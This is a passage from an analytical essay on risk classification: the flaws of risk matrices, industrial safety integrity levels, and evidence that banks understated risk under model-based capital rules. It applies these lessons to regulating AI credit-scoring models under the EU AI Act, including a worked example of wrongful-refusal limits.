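X has 47 times the expected loss of Y but a lower class. An organisation that spent its safety budget on medium risks first would remove an expected loss of 0.0051 and leave one of 0.2401. X and Z are almost the same hazard but are two classes apart. Someone who puts severity first could defend a matrix that departs from expected loss, but they could not defend this ranking, because X is also far more severe than Y.

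The grid does worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose a hazard's probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.3 then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 and is rated low-risk, while one with a severity of 0.6 has 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 and is rated medium-risk. Every medium-risk hazard of this kind has a smaller expected loss than every low-risk one, so an assessor would rank them more accurately by tossing a coin than by using the grid. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern to be common, because safety work has already made many of the most severe hazards rare.

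Better colouring prevents some of these errors. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the project-management blog Eight to Late, explains the conditions Cox proposed. Every hazard in the top class should have a higher expected loss than every hazard in the bottom class. A small change should not move a hazard from the bottom class straight to the top. As far as possible, hazards with equal expected losses should share a class. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid with three colours meets all the conditions. The left column and bottom row are low, the top right cell is high, and the other three cells are medium.

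Even this pattern ranks some hazards wrongly. If the cuts fall at one third and two thirds, a hazard with a probability of 0.33 and a severity of 0.99 is low-risk, while one with 0.34 for each is medium-risk, though the first has nearly three times the expected loss. No colouring can avoid all such errors, because hazards with equal expected losses lie along a curve and the cells have straight edges.

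How much this matters in practice is less clear. Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infection hazards from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The severe infections were much rarer than the mild ones, which is the pattern Cox warned about, but the matrix still separated low from medium risks correctly. Errors appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections to fill gaps in the data. But the low class covered a thousandfold range of expected losses, from 0.003 to 3. The researchers advise letting a matrix inform decisions but not drive them.

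A finer grid would not solve another problem in their data. The researchers scored HIV as 1,000 times more severe than Epstein-Barr virus, but Epstein-Barr had 900 times the expected loss because 90% of donors carried it, while one in a million carried HIV. Anyone who finds that ranking absurd disagrees with the severity scores or with using expected loss to rank risks.

Many organisations make more basic mistakes than these. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes a review in which most of the papers coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. The risk consultant Julian Talbot replies to critics that a poorly defined matrix, studied without the inputs people use with it, does not reflect real-world results. That is fair, and clear definitions do help. Two engineering standards define their classes much more carefully than most matrices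 do.

### Safety classes with defined content

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Its classes, called safety integrity levels (SILs), are bands of failure probability. Each SIL applies to a single safety function, not to the whole plant.

| Level | Systems that act only in an emergency: chance of failing when needed | Systems that work continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
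|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10^-5 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-6 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-8 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-9 |

Suppose the pressure in a reactor becomes dangerous once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, and the operator will accept at most one explosion in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in at most

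0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005

of emergencies, or one in 2,000, so it needs SIL 3. Someone still has to choose the acceptable rate of explosions. But an engineer who knows the level also knows the permitted failure rate to within a factor of ten, which nobody can work out from the AI Act's high-risk label.

Tenfold bands would be too wide for some purposes. If a regulator graded credit models this way, a model that wrongly refused 3% of one group and 8% of another would be in the same band, 1% to 10%, for both groups. The failure rates apply mainly to hardware, which breaks at random. A software fault is there from the start and causes a failure whenever a particular input arrives, so for software the standard uses the level to decide which development and testing methods engineers should follow.

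ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, bases its classes on ratings of severity, exposure and controllability. Leaving aside ratings of zero, severity runs from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 3 for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where a given fault would be dangerous, from 1 for very rarely to 4 for more than about a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from 1, if nearly every driver could prevent the harm, to 3, if preventing it would be difficult or impossible. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three ratings gives the same answer. A total of 10 means class D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 mean classes C, B and A. The ratings below are illustrative.

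| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering locks at motorway speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Both headlights go out on an unlit road | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | B |
| Radio suddenly plays at full volume | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | Ordinary quality management |

Engineers assign these ratings by assuming that the fault has happened and asking what would follow, so the ratings do not include the fault's probability. Engineers can therefore choose the class before anyone has designed the part, much as the EU can classify a credit model before anyone has used it. The class then helps to set a numerical target. For class D, random hardware faults should cause a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours.

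AI regulators could use the same order, classifying the situation by its severity and then attaching a failure limit to the class. The AI Act also sets the class first, but it leaves the provider to choose the limit. ISO 26262 would be an imperfect model. If the dangerous situation is very rare, even a fatal and uncontrollable fault gets only 7 points, which puts it in the lowest class. The standard also covers only malfunctions. A neural network that runs as designed but misses a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in this sense, so carmakers use another standard, ISO 21448, for such cases.

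### Capital rules and banks' own models

Bank regulators have gone further than AI regulators in letting companies measure their own risk. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The 1988 Basel I agreement sorted bank assets into classes with fixed risk weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%, and required capital worth 8% of the weighted total. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a loan of €1 million needed €80,000 of capital whether the borrower was thriving or close to bankruptcy. The weaker borrower would pay more interest, so the rule gave banks a reason to choose the riskier loans within each class.

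The Basel II agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, tried to correct this by letting banks use their own models. The most important input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The median probability in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) is 0.38%. At that probability, an unsecured loan of €1 million needs about €51,900 of capital. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Banks that did not want the expense could keep the fixed weights.

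The capital requirement for assets that banks hold to trade depended on each bank's own estimate of its ten-day 99% value at risk (VaR), multiplied by at least three. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of cases.

If losses follow a bell curve, the change makes almost no difference, since the two measures are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The change matters when there are rare, very large losses, which VaR can miss completely, as it did for System B in the earlier example.

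Expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR. A supervisor can test a bank's VaR by counting the days when losses exceeded it, but testing expected shortfall means estimating an average from a few very bad days. The new rules therefore still use VaR to test the models. An AI regulator could face the same choice between the measure that best captures the harm and the one an inspector can verify.

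### Evidence that banks understated their risk

Behn and colleagues compared estimates that affected a bank's capital with estimates that did not. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted the model-based approach, and these moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. The same company could therefore have one loan from a bank whose capital depended on the company's estimated probability of default, and another from a bank whose capital did not yet depend on it. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

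Correcting an error of that size on the median loan would raise the required capital from 5.19% of the loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%. The total effect was much larger because the capital formula is most sensitive when the probability of default is low, and banks understated those probabilities the most. Among the 25% of model-based loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. The researchers roughly estimated that using actual default rates for all model-based loans would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of those loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

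The gap appeared every year from 2008, during the financial crisis, to 2012, by which time the German economy had recovered. This makes it less likely that the banks were just making honest mistakes in a crisis. The gap was also wider at banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low estimate. Banks charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests they knew that these loans were riskier than their estimates implied. The interest figures are weaker evidence, because the researchers had to infer them from other data and could do so for only a small share of loans.

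Behn and colleagues found no significant fall in the estimates for existing loans after those loans moved to the model-based approach, and the problem was worse among loans that banks made after the reform. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. One innocent explanation is that each model underestimates the risk of some companies, and the bank whose model underestimates a company's risk the most offers the best terms and wins the business. That bank would still have too little capital. The approach also favoured large banks, since few others could afford it. Banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not.

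Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found a similar problem in trading. They used 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. If a bank's 99% VaR is right, its daily losses should exceed that figure about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. The average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, so the banks' estimates were too low when accurate ones mattered most.

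Market turmoil explains only part of this. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time and allowed for shocks that hit all banks at once. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its VaR 1.17 more times in the next quarter, more than twice the average. Raising new capital is expensive for a bank that is short of it, so it gains more from reporting low risk.

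Regulators penalise banks for underestimating VaR. They count the times a bank's losses exceeded its VaR over the past year and assign it a class: green for up to four, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. Higher counts can raise the multiplier from three to four. But the test often misclassifies banks. Over 250 trading days, a bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of leaving the green class by chance alone, and a bank whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should has about a 44% chance of staying in it.

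The boundary between the classes also seems to affect how banks behave. Banks just inside the yellow class had almost five times as many excess losses in the following quarter as banks just inside the green class. Begley and colleagues think that green banks report more carefully to avoid extra scrutiny, while yellow banks already face much of it. Worse models at yellow banks are a less likely explanation, because model quality probably doesn't drop so sharply between the fourth excess loss and the fifth.

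Regulators responded by setting a floor on the results of banks' models. Under the final Basel III rules, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €55 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it then needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.4 billion. The EU is phasing in the floor between 2025 and 2030.

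The floor limits how much a bank can gain by understating risk, but it also requires extra capital from a bank whose assets are as safe as its models estimate. While the models' total stays below the floor, making its loans safer doesn't further reduce the capital the bank must hold.

A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), favours simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets without weighting them by risk. Used alone, a leverage ratio would bring back the old incentive to choose riskier assets, so it works better as a backstop. The United States may also simplify its rules. Lawyers writing on Columbia Law School's blog report that its banking agencies proposed changes on 19 March 2026. The plan would introduce a single set of risk-based calculations, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

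### How far the banking evidence applies to AI

The banking studies support the EU's decision not to let providers' own risk estimates determine whether a system with a listed use is high-risk. They also give reason for caution in the parts of AI regulation where such estimates do matter, including the test thresholds and acceptable residual risk of high-risk systems and the capability tiers that developers of general-purpose models set for themselves. Banks understated their risk even though supervisors had approved their models and the rules required yearly validation. Risk hacking by AI providers could be at least as common where supervision is lighter.

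It could also be harder to detect. Researchers caught the banks because several of them had rated the same companies, a central register held the ratings, and defaults were easy to observe. An AI system's mistakes often go unrecorded, and usually nobody else has estimated the same risk. A regulator could create a comparison by giving several providers the same test cases, much as the European Banking Authority asks banks to run their models on common portfolios.

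Banks and the providers of credit models also have different interests. A bank loses money when a borrower defaults, so it has some reason to want an accurate estimate, whatever figure it reports. The provider of a credit model loses little when a bank uses the model to refuse someone who would have repaid.

On the other hand, a bank that lowers its default estimates immediately saves capital on every loan they cover, while an AI provider gains from a low estimate only if it can then skip a safeguard or pass a test it would otherwise have failed. The banking studies do not measure how strong that incentive is, and they cover a period before regulators tightened the rules. They are good evidence that companies respond to rules of this kind, but not of how much AI providers would understate their risk.

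AI regulators could set a similar floor. For example, a provider with good measurements might be allowed to test its system less often, but no result would excuse it from a fixed minimum of duties for its tier. The banking experience also suggests giving providers fewer choices. In Germany, the mismatch between risk weights and actual losses was greater under an advanced version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs, although the data were too few to test this difference rigorously.

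Some banks will have to follow both kinds of regulation in the same software. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a model that only calculates a bank's capital for consumer loans is not high-risk, but one that also scores applicants is. If a bank has separate models for the two tasks, only the scoring model is high-risk, even if it uses the capital model's results as an input. An error in the capital model could then affect applicants through the scoring model, so an inspector would need to check where the scoring model's inputs come from.

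### A worked translation for the credit model

Suppose a bank's credit model handles 200,000 loan applications a year, 160,000 from employees and 40,000 from self-employed people. The figures and limits here are invented, but an authority could follow the same steps with real ones.

The authority first defines the event as the bank refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it in full. It must also specify the denominator. In this example the denominator is all applicants in each group, and the bank wrongly refuses 3% of employees and 8% of the self-employed. If 90% of employees and 60% of the self-employed would repay, the same mistakes affect 3.3% and 13.3% of the applicants who would repay. A provider that could choose the denominator would probably report the lower figures.

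The authority next assigns a severity class. The European Commission says credit scoring is on the high-risk list because it often determines access to essential services, such as housing, electricity and telecommunications. That is a reason to class a wrongful refusal as serious. The Commission does not count loans for leisure or travel as essential, so a model used only for holiday loans would not be high-risk, and the authority might put a wrongly refused holiday loan in a lower class. Refusals based on ethnic origin would need their own class, because an authority that treats the right to equal treatment as a strict limit could not accept any rate above zero.

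The authority then picks its measures and sets a limit for each. Here it allows an average of at most 5% and a worst-group rate of at most 6%.

| | Applicants | Wrongly refused | Rate | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 160,000 | 4,800 | 3% | 6% | Pass |
| Self-employed | 40,000 | 3,200 | 8% | 6% | Fail |
| Everyone | 200,000 | 8,000 | 4% | 5% | Pass |

A regulator who looked only at the average would approve the model. The average is low because four out of five applicants are employees. If more than 40% were self-employed, the average would also exceed the 5% limit. Expected shortfall would add little here because every wrongful refusal counts as the same loss, but it would be useful if the authority counted a refused mortgage as worse than a refused car loan.

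To meet the group limit, the bank would have to reduce wrongful refusals of self-employed applicants from 3,200 to 2,400. It could do this by lending to almost all of these applicants, which would leave many with debts they cannot repay. The authority therefore also needs a limit on the share of loans that default.

The 3,200 figure is the hardest to obtain, because the bank never observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Default estimates are easier to check, since they concern people who already have loans. One solution is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. Suppose the model would refuse 12,000 self-employed applicants, and the bank lends to 600 of them. If 160 (26.7%) repay, the bank can estimate that about 3,200 of the 12,000 would have repaid, or 8% of all self-employed applicants. The 95% range for that share is about 6.9% to 9.1%, so the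 model clearly fails. With only 100 test loans, the range would be about 5.4% to 10.6%, which is inconclusive.

In this test, the other 440 borrowers would default, which would cost the bank €2.2 million at €5,000 each and harm the borrowers too. The bank could instead lend only to borderline applicants, or find out how people it refused repaid loans from other lenders. Both methods are cheaper, but borderline applicants and people whom another lender accepted are probably more reliable than the rest of those the model refuses. The bank would have to correct for this, and a provider could again choose the correction that suited it.

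The bank also needs to monitor the model after release. It can check refusal rates for each group every month and missed payments on the test loans after a year, without waiting for the loans to end. The authority should decide in advance what happens if a result is inconclusive. With 100 test loans, the bank fails if it has to show that the rate is below 6%, but passes if the authority has to show that it is above 6%. The second rule gives the bank a reason to make as few test loans as possible.

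The authority should also state in advance what result would reopen the classification. Under the AI Act, the model would be in the same tier whether the rate was 8% or 0.8%. If this model failed a limit, that could only reopen the question of whether its residual risk is acceptable, and the bank might have to redesign it, add safeguards or stop using it for self-employed applicants.

A significant redesign would also end the exemption for a model already in use when the high-risk duties began. The European Commission says that if a bank also uses the model to calculate capital, the banking rules' definition of a material change will be relevant to deciding whether a redesign is significant.

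Only the Commission can start the procedure to take credit scoring off the list, and it could state publicly what evidence it would want. For example, it might promise to review the entry if independent tests showed a rate of wrongful refusals below 0.5% in every group, at nine out of ten lenders, for three years in a row. It would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was significant and whether removing the entry would weaken the protection of people's rights.

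The same measurements could help the Commission add uses to Annex III, because it must show that a new use is at least as risky as those already listed. The annex covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. If tests found that car insurers' models wrongly refused cover to 12% of some group, the Commission could compare that with the 8% for credit. It would still have to judge whether being unable to insure a car is as serious as being refused a loan.
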